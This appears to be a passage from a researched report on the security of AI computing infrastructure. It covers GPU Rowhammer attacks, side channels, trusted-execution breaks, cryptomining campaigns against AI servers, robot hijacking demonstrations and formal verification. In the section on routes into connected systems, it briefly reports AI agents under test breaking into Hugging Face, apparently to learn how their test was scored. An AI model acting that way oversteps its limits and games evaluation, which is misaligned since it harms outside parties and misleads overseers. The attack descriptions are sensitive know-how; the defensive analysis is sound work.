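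With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one double flip an hour. The card detects each one and shuts down all running programs. If a restart takes 18 minutes, as one study of cloud machines found, the card is unavailable nearly a quarter of the time. After nine double flips in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under warranty. A dishonest owner could presumably use this to get a new card.

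The shutdown also comes late. The card keeps using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds, and the researchers needed less than one to take over a computer whose IOMMU was off. Triple flips are worse because ECC treats them as a single error in a different bit. The card then flips that fourth bit, records a successful correction and keeps running. The team found one usable triple flip and used it to gain root access while both ECC and the IOMMU were on.

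That last result comes from one triple flip in one card, found after four days of searching by an attacker who had sole use of the card. Most A6000s with both defences on would probably take longer to attack, and some might have no usable triple flip in the banks an attacker tries. But bits in the A5000 that the researchers rented flipped more than three times as often per gigabyte. They couldn't test that card with ECC because the cloud company didn't let customers turn it on.

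| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, RTX A6000 | What the attacker gained | With ECC on | With the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | Stopped | No bearing on this attack |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the card and of main memory | Stopped | Confined to the card |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the card, then root access | Stopped | Still succeeded |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the card and of main memory | Stopped | Confined to the card |
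| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root access | Still succeeded | Still succeeded, using a triple flip |

(The flip counts are those that Lin and colleagues compiled for comparison.)

### Which cards are affected

Some press coverage has confused the IOMMU's role. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* says that GeForge works "even when IOMMU is disabled", which implies that disabling it makes the attack harder. According to Wan and colleagues' own slides, the attack can reach main memory only when there is no IOMMU.

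The researchers report bit flips on at least five NVIDIA models. Four are workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The fifth is the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. Wan and colleagues found over 1,100 flips on it. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards from two generations, Ampere and the newer Ada, and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable, so the card in the 2025 experiment was not unusual.

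All five models belong to the Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory, but that combination may not be enough to make a card vulnerable. Although the main text of *GPUThor* reports bit flips on every GDDR6 card tested from this family of chips, its appendix lists two that produced none, the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080. The paper also reports no flips on several Ada cards, on the RTX 4090, or on the A30, which uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA's notice warns that four generations, up to Blackwell, may be affected, but it doesn't say that anyone has flipped bits on all of them.

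HBM matters most for large models, since NVIDIA's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs use it. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100. But it cites tests in which researchers connected HBM2 chips to special equipment and flipped bits after about 20,000 activations, so the cells themselves are not immune. On the A100, the attack patterns may have been wrong for the memory's protection, or the built-in error correction may have hidden single flips.

 

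Attackers may later find flips on a card where none have been found so far. The number found on the A6000 rose from eight in four banks in 2025 to more than 57,000 in four banks a year later because attackers had learned more about the memory, not because the memory had become worse.

### Side channels

A side channel leaks information through the physical effects of a computation, such as its duration, power use or radiation. All of these Rowhammer attacks depend on one. NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses share a memory bank, but an attacker can find out by timing reads, because alternating between two rows in the same bank takes longer than alternating between rows in different banks.

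*GPUThor* measured another timing leak. When ECC corrects a bit, the card reports this to the driver, and a program that normally finishes in 4.5 milliseconds takes 7.6. An ordinary user can therefore tell when a correction has happened. The delay reveals only a memory error, not anything about a model, but attackers can learn secret data in the same way whenever the time or power a step needs depends on that data.

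*GPUBreach* lists two earlier attacks, Leaky DNN and Spy in the GPU Box, that recovered model parameters through side channels on GPUs. Leaky DNN (2020) exploited the moments when a GPU switches from one program to another. The blog Unmitigated Risk describes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights by observing encrypted memory. A competitor renting the same GPU as the robot company might therefore learn something about the company's model without permission to read the file.

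In LeftoverLocals (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf used a simpler method to recover a language model's responses from a GPU. They read memory that still held another program's data. Because the attacker reads the data itself, this isn't strictly a side channel, and software can prevent it by clearing the memory between users. Timing differences are harder to remove. Developers can make every case take as long as the slowest one, but they then lose the time saved in the faster cases.

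Rowhammer may also work as a side channel. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the values stored around it, so an attacker could in principle infer neighbouring data from which cells flip. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in the A6000's memory and suggested such an attack, but did not carry it out.

### Trusted execution environments

Suppose the robot company wants to run its model on a rented machine without letting the machine's owner copy the weights or read customers' messages. Chipmakers sell a feature for this purpose called a trusted execution environment, which keeps code and data encrypted in memory and separate from the rest of the machine. According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), NVIDIA, AMD and Intel promise that nobody can view or alter the protected data, even if an intruder has taken over the operating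 system's core.

The customer also needs to know that the protection is on. The chip therefore signs a statement, called an attestation, that it is running the code the customer asked for. The customer sends its weights only after checking the signature.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a small device between the memory and the rest of the computer to record the encrypted traffic. According to CyberInsider, the equipment, some of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's core, which a machine's owner already controls.

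Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one location, an observer without the key sees only two patterns and can tell when an answer repeats. Once the observer learns one answer, they know them all. The researchers used leaks of this general kind to recover the keys that sign attestations.

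With such a key, a dishonest host can sign a false statement, so the customer's check succeeds even though the model runs with no protection. NVIDIA's version was affected too, although the researchers had tapped the main processor's memory and not the GPU's. According to SecurityWeek, NVIDIA's attestation relies on that processor's protected environment. TEE.fail works on DDR5 memory, which the newest servers use. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks, published a month earlier, used similar devices but worked only on the older DDR4 memory.

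Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. Both companies consider attacks that need physical access to be outside the threat model of these products.

That position is coherent, and for some customers it is sufficient. A large cloud company guards its buildings, and its customers may mainly worry about an intruder on the network or a curious administrator working remotely. But many people buy this protection because they don't trust the host, and the host always has physical access. An attestation shows what kind of chip signed it, but not whether the chip is in a guarded building or on somebody's workbench. A customer who rents from an unknown company therefore gets much less protection than the feature's description suggests.

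Physical access isn't always necessary either. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023), the first attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's system using only software, and a flaw Google found in 2025 in how AMD's processors check updates to their internal code.

### Chips altered before delivery

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Few companies that design chips also make them, so a design passes through several firms before it becomes a product. The buyer receives a sealed package with billions of transistors.

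Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed in *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016) how small such a change can be. They had a processor manufactured with an extra circuit that collects a little charge each time a particular wire switches. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely for enough charge to build up. A program that switches it fast enough makes the circuit change one stored bit, which gives that program the highest privileges. The trigger resembles Rowhammer, but this weakness was added deliberately.

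No confirmed trojan in a commercial AI chip is widely known. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because anyone who plants a trojan will design it to pass buyers' tests. It more strongly suggests that most attackers find the method unattractive, since they can get similar results by renting a GPU.

### Access, cost and repair

| | Access the attacker needs | Cost | What the operator can do |
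|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer on a GPU | Permission to run a program on the card | Rented computing time: about a minute on an A6000 without ECC, four days with it | Turn on ECC and the IOMMU, update the driver, avoid sharing cards; replace the card for a full cure |
| Side channels | Usually a program on the same machine, or an instrument close to it | Mostly skill and patience | Change the software to hide a known leak; stop sharing the hardware |
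| Physical attacks on trusted execution environments | The machine itself and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 in equipment | Choose a host with good physical security, since the makers plan no fix |
| Trojans | A place in the chip's design or manufacture | Probably very high | Replace the chip, if anyone finds the trojan |

If the robot company rents time on shared GPUs, Rowhammer is the most pressing of the four, because any other customer could carry out the attack without special equipment or a visit to the building. If the company runs its own machines and lets nobody else use them, an outsider has to break in through the software first. Side channels and physical attacks matter more for the robots than in a data centre, because a thief can take a robot to a garage and measure its power use for weeks.

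All four flaws take longer to repair than most software flaws. Ollama's developers proposed a fix for their memory error 23 days after they heard of it, and every user could install the fix for free. The owner of an A6000 can turn on ECC today, but the cells that flip will remain for the life of the card. Memory makers have designed stronger protections, but these help only people who buy the chips that contain them. An operator therefore determines much of its security against hardware flaws when it chooses what to buy or rent, possibly years before anyone publishes the attack.

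## The damage that exploited flaws cause

A flaw does no damage until somebody exploits it, and the robot company might run a vulnerable server for years without attracting an attacker. If an attacker comes, the loss depends first on what they obtain. The table lists six possibilities, roughly in order of how much evidence supports each.

| What the attacker obtains | Example for the robot company | Seen in real attacks? |
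|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Strangers mine cryptocurrency on its GPUs | Yes, on thousands of servers |
| Data or weights | Someone copies customers' addresses or the pedestrian model | Often for data and passwords, less often for models |
| A route into connected systems | An intruder moves from the model server to the fleet's controls | Yes |
| Shutdown | Robots stop, or customers can't track parcels | Yes, often as a side effect of another crime |
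| Changed decisions | The network labels a person as free pavement | Yes for spam filters; otherwise mostly shown by researchers |
| Physical harm | A robot hits someone | Mostly demonstrations |

### Hijacked computing power

Langflow is a program for assembling AI applications from ready-made blocks. One of its functions checks users' code, but a flaw catalogued in 2025 made it run the code too, even when a stranger had sent it. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attackers who used the flaw to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one attacker's control. The program they installed could only flood other computers with traffic until they stopped responding. It didn't mine cryptocurrency or spread to neighbouring machines, and it couldn't survive a restart. The main victims were therefore the people whose computers it flooded,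 while Langflow's users mostly lost bandwidth.

Cashdollar, who works for the network company Akamai, thinks AI servers attract criminals because they have powerful hardware and fast connections. Teams also tend to set them up as experiments without a firewall, and company networks often don't restrict their outgoing traffic. He gives no count of hijacked servers, so his report is good evidence that the attacks happened but gives little indication of their scale.

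There are better figures for cryptocurrency mining. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) reports that researchers at Black Lotus Labs have traced more than 3,400 victims of one campaign since April 2026, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. Most seemed to run vulnerable versions of AI programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama, but hundreds ran a PDF converter or a code-hosting tool. The infected machines find their control server by reading four words of a poem on GitHub. The attackers have changed those words 11 times, each time sending every infected machine to a new server, so blocking one address doesn't help for long. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* adds that the flaw the attackers probably used to enter LiteLLM had a fix in April, and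 that they began scanning broadly in May. Many of these victims could probably have avoided infection by updating promptly.

The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports an Elastic Security Labs investigation into a break-in of late October 2026. The attackers found an internet-exposed job service for Ray, a framework that spreads AI work over many machines. The service runs the commands it receives. The attackers listed the GPUs, gained root access and installed cryptocurrency miners, along with a program that hid the miners' files and processes and loaded again at every start.

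They also replaced the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools get their readings from. The false version reported that the GPUs were 0% busy, with random temperatures between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and random power readings between 100 and 200 watts. An operator's dashboard would have shown cool, idle cards, though a careful engineer might have wondered about the power readings, since many idle cards draw well under 100 watts. A meter on the machine's power cable would have shown the real load, because the attackers could only falsify what the software reported.

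Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* describes an earlier campaign against Ray that also hid GPU use from Ray's own measurements and limited processor use to about 60%. At that limit, 50 days of mining earn what 30 days would otherwise earn, so attackers earn more if the limit extends the time before discovery by more than two-thirds. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes a miner with a limit of 50% that attackers tried to install on a decoy Ollama server. Oligo found more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet but could confirm only some of them as vulnerable or compromised.

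Removing a cryptocurrency miner may not end the theft of computing power either. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes attackers who added a component labelled "GPU Performance Monitor" to an image-generation program. The component downloaded their software again every six hours.

### Stolen data and models

Miners often steal as well. Wiz's *Cryptomining campaign exploiting exposed Ray AI infrastructure* reports that the group behind the earlier Ray campaign also took database credentials, cloud tokens, source code, and companies' own AI models and data. Attackers therefore steal models in practice, not only in laboratory experiments. The stolen models may not have been worth much, though, since many companies' models are public models with small changes.

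Other groups make money from the data directly. The Hacker News' *TeamPCP Worm Exploits Cloud Infrastructure to Build Criminal Infrastructure* (2026) describes a gang that attacked open Ray dashboards and other cloud services around Christmas 2025. The gang used the machines for extortion, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining, and published data from victims in five countries. It relied on existing tools, known flaws and common configuration mistakes.

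By contrast, side-channel attacks that recover a model's weights from timing or power use have mostly been confined to research, because an intruder who can copy the model file has no reason to spend weeks measuring a chip.

### Routes into connected systems

The first machine an attacker breaks into may hold nothing valuable but still give access to others that hold something valuable. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports attacks through Marimo, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run Python code. One attacker moved from Marimo to a bastion, the gateway that administrators use to reach a company's internal machines. This took eight seconds, which is too little time for any security team to respond to an alarm.

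Attackers also use hijacked servers to attack others. The machines in the poem campaign scan the internet for new victims and exploit them, and some have begun trying passwords on login pages.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The harm was unauthorised access to an outside company's systems, and OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score them.

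### Changed decisions and shutdowns

Attackers change the decisions of real AI systems when, for example, spammers constantly rewrite their messages to get past learned filters. The evidence for attacks on higher-stakes decisions comes mostly from researchers. Zhao and colleagues corrupted a model's answers on their own server, and Lin and colleagues ruined image classifiers on cards they controlled. The consultancy Ankura (2026) found no reports of anyone using GPUThor, which defeats error-correcting memory, against a real target.

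Criminals may already have had the access they needed to tamper with AI models. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial database of attacks on AI, notes that intruders on Ray machines could find Hugging Face tokens and use them to replace a company's published models with malicious ones, though it doesn't report that this happened. In Elastic's case, the attackers had root access and could have altered any model on the machine. Instead they falsified the GPU readings, which deceived the operator but didn't change what the models did.

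Shutdowns are more common, but attackers often cause them while doing something else. According to Oligo, criminal groups competing for the same Ray machines shut down each other's cryptocurrency miners and often the owner's legitimate work too. To the owner, this may look like an unreliable server. Attackers can also shut down an AI service deliberately by flooding it with requests, as they have long done to websites.

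### Physical harm

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist, who had agreed to the experiment, drove it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and from there could reach the transmission and, at low speed, the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep's flaw did not involve AI, but the delivery robot also has a mobile connection and motor controllers in one machine.

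In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a robot, and a hijacked robot could then take over other Unitree robots nearby.

Both were demonstrations, and real attackers have done something milder. In 2024, intruders took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in American homes, drove them around and shouted racist abuse through their loudspeakers. They frightened people but are not known to have injured anyone. But a vacuum cleaner is too light to do much harm, so the lack of known injuries should give little reassurance to a company whose robots weigh 40 kilograms.

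### Why most observed damage is ordinary crime

Incentives explain much of the pattern. An attacker can earn money by mining cryptocurrency on any GPU, without knowing who owns it or what it is for, and the same program works on thousands of servers. Changing a model's decision benefits an attacker only if they have a stake in that decision. For example, somebody who makes the robot misread a pedestrian gains nothing they can sell and risks a long prison sentence.

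Difficulty is a good explanation for the rarity of hardware attacks. GPUThor's most powerful version took days of searching, while attacking an open Ray service takes no such work. But difficulty doesn't explain why intruders with root access leave the models alone, since gaining that access was the hard part.

Under-reporting probably distorts the record too. Mining is relatively easy to notice from outside because the machines have to contact a mining service, and this contact was the main thing the first 900 victims of the poem campaign had in common. Theft of weights is harder to notice because the original stays in place, and people may attribute a corrupted answer to the model's usual unreliability. Decoys have a similar bias. Akamai's false Ollama server had no customers and no valuable model, so it would mostly attract attackers who don't care whose server they use, rather than those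 who want a particular company's weights.

Under-reporting is a weaker explanation for the lack of physical harm, because people notice when a vehicle injures someone. Investigators might still mistake an attack for a malfunction. Incentives seem to matter most for software attacks. This is only partly reassuring, because incentives can change faster than hardware or code. A government at war may want an enemy's robots to crash even if nobody can make money from it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no financial motive, so nobody would have predicted the break-in from the economics of crime.

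### How 272 experts rated the risk

The record contains little about rare, targeted attacks, so another approach is to ask experts what they expect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

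The experts considered 24 risks from AI. One was security vulnerabilities, which the study defines as exploitable flaws in AI systems, development tools and hardware that lead to unauthorised access, data breaches or manipulated behaviour. Experts judged severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and 103 claimed expertise in this one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion). They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

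Security vulnerabilities were not among the top five risks by severity, but the next few risks may have scored almost as high, since the averages of the top five ran only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. One of the five was the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, which is a separate risk from flaws in AI systems. With precautions in place, the experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five risks more than 10%. Security vulnerabilities were not among those five, so the experts' estimate for them was between 5% and 10%.

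They considered finance highly vulnerable to such flaws. They thought the companies that supply computing power and data were also vulnerable to them, though fairly safe from most other AI risks.

A chance of at least 5% is hard to reconcile with the damage seen so far. The poem campaign would have had to cost the owners of its 3,400 servers about $29 million per server to reach $100 billion. The experts might still be right, since catastrophes usually have no precedent. But they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance, including toxic content and unequal performance across groups, which suggests that some experts used 5% or 10% to mean "I can't rule it out".

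Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most. Most of the experts (79%) came from Europe or North America. The categories also overlap, so an expert might have counted a stolen customer database under loss of privacy instead. The last round ended months before the breach of Hugging Face, which might have changed some answers.

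### What sets the size of the damage

For an operator, the size of a possible loss is easier to work out than its probability. Suppose the robot company has 500 robots, and each loses it €10 for every hour it can't deliver. If an attack stops n robots for t hours, the direct loss is

10 × n × t euros.

An attacker may be able to use the same flaw to stop one robot for three hours, which costs €30, or the whole fleet for two days, which costs €240,000. The difference comes from how many robots the attacker can reach and how long they go unnoticed.

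The permissions of the exploited program determine what the attacker can initially do on the first machine. An attacker who takes over a program that can only read last month's delivery statistics gets only those statistics, but the same flaw exposes every file on the server if the company runs the program with full administrator rights. Attackers may also use a second flaw to gain more permissions than the first program had.

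Connections then determine which other machines attackers can reach. Miller and Valasek could reach the Jeep's brakes only because the entertainment system had a path to them. For the robot company, the worst case is probably a break-in at the server that sends orders to the fleet, since an intruder there can reach all 500 robots without attacking any of them individually.

The number of identical copies affects whether an attack happens at all, as well as how much it costs. Suppose a thief needs €20,000 worth of work to find a way to unlock the parcel compartment, and each robot carries €100 worth of parcels. Robbing one robot would lose money, but the same method opens all 500, which together carry €50,000 worth. A larger fleet also takes longer to repair. If the robots need new firmware by cable and a technician can update 20 a day, the last robot returns to work after 25 days.

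Detecting an attack sooner greatly reduces some kinds of damage and hardly affects others. If eight GPUs rent for $2 an hour each, a cryptocurrency miner who uses them for a day takes $384 worth of computing time, and one who hides for 30 days takes $11,520 worth. But an intruder can steal a model's weights in minutes. A model with seven billion weights of two bytes each is a 14-gigabyte file, which takes less than two minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A four-minute recovery, which was fast enough for parcels, would leave time to copy the file twice.

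## Proving that a component has no exploitable flaw

Anyone who accepts the strict reading needs evidence that a system has no exploitable flaw. Testing can't provide it, because a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input. The High-Level Expert Group consulted on its draft guidelines in the winter of 2018–19. In *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Avin and Belfield advised it to add formal verification, the use of machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets a written specification. They cited the method's success with the CompCert compiler and the seL4 operating-system kernel, and thought it "could be applied to AI systems".

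### A proof about reading a list

Suppose a program on the robot company's server adds up the first k numbers in a list called a. The list holds n numbers, in positions 0 to n − 1.

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < k:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The first step is to write the specification, which here requires that i is at least 0 and less than n whenever the program reads a[i]. It also needs the precondition 0 ≤ k ≤ n, which must be true before the program starts. Specialists often write such claims as {P} C {Q}, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains. This means that if P is true before the program C runs, then Q is true afterwards.

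The proof uses an invariant, a statement that remains true however often the loop repeats. A suitable one is 0 ≤ i ≤ k.

1. At the start i is 0 and k is at least 0, so the invariant is true.
2. The loop repeats only if i < k. Adding 1 to i then gives at most k, so the invariant is still true.
3. At each read, i is at least 0 and less than k, and k is at most n. So i is less than n, and the read stays inside the list.

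These three steps cover every possible list and every permitted k. In practice a program called a proof assistant checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote the proof.

The proof depends on the precondition, which the calling code has to guarantee. In the Ollama flaw, k came from an uploaded file. Verifying the calling code would have required proving that k ≤ n, which was impossible until the fix added a size check.

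A program that reads nothing and always answers 0 would also meet this specification. To exclude it, the specification must require the final total to equal a[0] + … + a[k − 1]. A proof of functional correctness shows that a program does everything its specification describes and nothing else.

A valid proof can also fail to hold on a real machine. Suppose a similar program reads m numbers from position s onwards, after checking that s + m ≤ n. That check is enough for ordinary whole numbers, but many programs use 32-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 4,294,967,295. If an attacker sends s = 4,294,967,290 and m = 10, the machine calculates the sum as 4, the check passes, and the program reads far outside the list. A proof about ordinary whole numbers wouldn't cover this case. The first proof likewise assumes that no other program shortens the list during the loop, that the compiler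 translates the code correctly, and that the memory returns what the program stored, which a Rowhammer attack can prevent. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work for the guarantee to hold.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine every other program. A microkernel keeps this privileged part small by running device drivers and most other services as ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) described the first complete proof of functional correctness for a general-purpose kernel. That microkernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (the human-readable form of a processor's instructions), compared with tens of millions of lines in Linux.

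The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, a more detailed specification of how, and the C code itself. It shows that the detailed specification allows only behavior that the abstract one permits, and that the C code behaves only as the detailed one permits. Anything proved about the short abstract specification, in the {P} C {Q} form, is therefore also true of the C code.

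Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it took about 20, including nine spent on general tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take only six person-years. Kleppmann (2025) calculated in *Prediction* that each line of C needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. The full proof script would fill about 3,500 A4 pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that produced it.

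Most of this effort went into proving more than 150 invariants. One of them is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Every kernel operation has to preserve it, even those that seem unrelated to it, so the work of verifying a change depends less on the change's size than on how many invariants it affects. A new request that combined several existing ones took less than a week to verify. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions elsewhere, and re-verification took about a person-year.

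Attempting the proof also exposed flaws. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found 144 more. Many were simple typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The finished proof shows that the kernel never crashes, never enters an endless loop, and can't be subverted by malformed requests or buffer overflows, provided the assumptions hold. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that cover the compiled machine code, access control and the flow of information between programs. These later proofs don't apply to every version of seL4, but where they do, a hijacked program can't alter another program's data without permission.

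seL4's developers say that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of testing and use. That is their own account of their own product, but they also admit to defects in every kind of unverified code in the project, such as the start-up code. The comparison is informative because the same team wrote both parts. It's not a perfectly fair one, since some of the unverified parts, such as support for several processor cores, are also harder to write.

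The proofs' assumptions matter a great deal for AI. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be correct for the proofs to hold, including the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware. The proof of confidentiality does not cover timing channels. The proofs also assume that only the main processor writes to memory directly, or that any other device that does so behaves properly. GPUs write to memory directly. If the robot company ran seL4 on a server with an A6000, the proof would hold only if the company also had a verified driver for the card. *GPUBreach* found dozens of unchecked values in NVIDIA's driver.

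### Random tests of a verified compiler

A compiler translates C programs into the machine code that processors run, and it can introduce errors. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof.

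In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

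Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made early versions of CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, miscompile programs. The bugs were in the front end, which prepares the C code for translation and which the proof didn't cover. One made a function return 0 instead of 1 because the front end mishandled a comparison with a negative number. They found another problem in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number in one field of an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an invalid instruction, though the next tool in the chain caught it.

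CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case in which it generated wrong code. This doesn't show that no flaws remained, because random testing can miss a flaw that an attacker would find. But the same method had quickly found errors in every competing compiler, in the part that CompCert's proof covered.

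A verified compiler doesn't correct the program it compiles. CompCert's guarantee covers only programs whose behaviour the C standard defines, and the standard doesn't define what happens when a program reads outside a buffer. If the Ollama code that lacked a size check had been written in C, the guarantee wouldn't have applied to it.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The search took more than eight months.

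| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk or clients | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside one request |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment made the tool accept incorrect programs |

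The hidden-command bug works like SQL injection. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check whether a client's data contained any, so a client could hide commands in its data. A proof about what the server does with each command is of little use if outsiders can insert their own commands this way.

The researchers exposed a gap in IronFleet's specification by changing only seven lines of the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee the missing property. Both sides were experts reading the same formal specification, and an ordinary customer who hears that a product is "verified" is even less likely to know which properties that covers.

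An assertion in Chapar's test program was supposed to check that a photo had arrived before the post that mentioned it, but it repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail. A proof assistant will confirm a statement of this kind.

The researchers looked hard for mistakes in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers agree, and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. Code generated from a verified function did run out of memory and crash once, when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, but the proof hadn't covered memory use.

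Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes, so their numbers don't give a general rate. The pattern is still plausible. The faulty connecting pieces were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the code that the proofs assumed was correct. This helps defenders, who can feasibly test a few hundred lines thoroughly, and the researchers' testing tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts.

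### Removing one class of flaw

Ruling out one type of flaw everywhere takes less work than ruling out every flaw in one small program. Memory errors are the usual target because they have long made up around 70% of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ products. In a memory-safe language such as Rust, the compiler rejects programs that might use memory after freeing it, and the compiled program checks that array indexes are within bounds as it runs. This gives programmers a limited guarantee without requiring them to write a proof.

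Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust several years ago. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android*, by Google's Vander Stoep (2025), reports that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. It also reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++.

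One flaw is a small sample, but even if four more were hidden in the same five million lines, the rate would be one per million, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++. The comparison probably makes Rust look somewhat better than it should, because people have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer.

Rust has the same kind of loophole as Go, since programmers can mark code as "unsafe" and take over some of the compiler's responsibilities. About 4% of Android's Rust is unsafe, or roughly 200,000 lines. If those lines were as error-prone as C, one would expect 200 vulnerabilities in them. Google found one, in the image-decoding library CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before release. Android's memory manager would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it anyway, because it places inaccessible areas next to large blocks of memory, so the overflow caused a crash.

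Rust wouldn't have prevented more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, because they weren't memory-safety flaws. The same is true of many flaws in AI software. The ShadowMQ flaws were in Python, which is already memory-safe, and a program written in any language can lack a login. Few companies can also afford to rewrite all their old code. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* describes Google's compromise for the phone's modem, which was to add a Rust component for reading one type of internet message to firmware that still contains tens of megabytes of C and C++ code. Replacing only one component makes sense if it handles data from strangers.

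CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, brings similar protection to existing C programs. A program normally refers to data by its address, which is just a number. On a CHERI processor, the reference also contains the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. A hidden tag marks the reference as genuine, and the processor clears the tag if a program overwrites the reference with ordinary data, so an attacker can't forge a reference. The processor stops any attempt to read outside the limits. CHERI would probably have blocked Ollama's reading error, provided the memory manager had set limits for each buffer.

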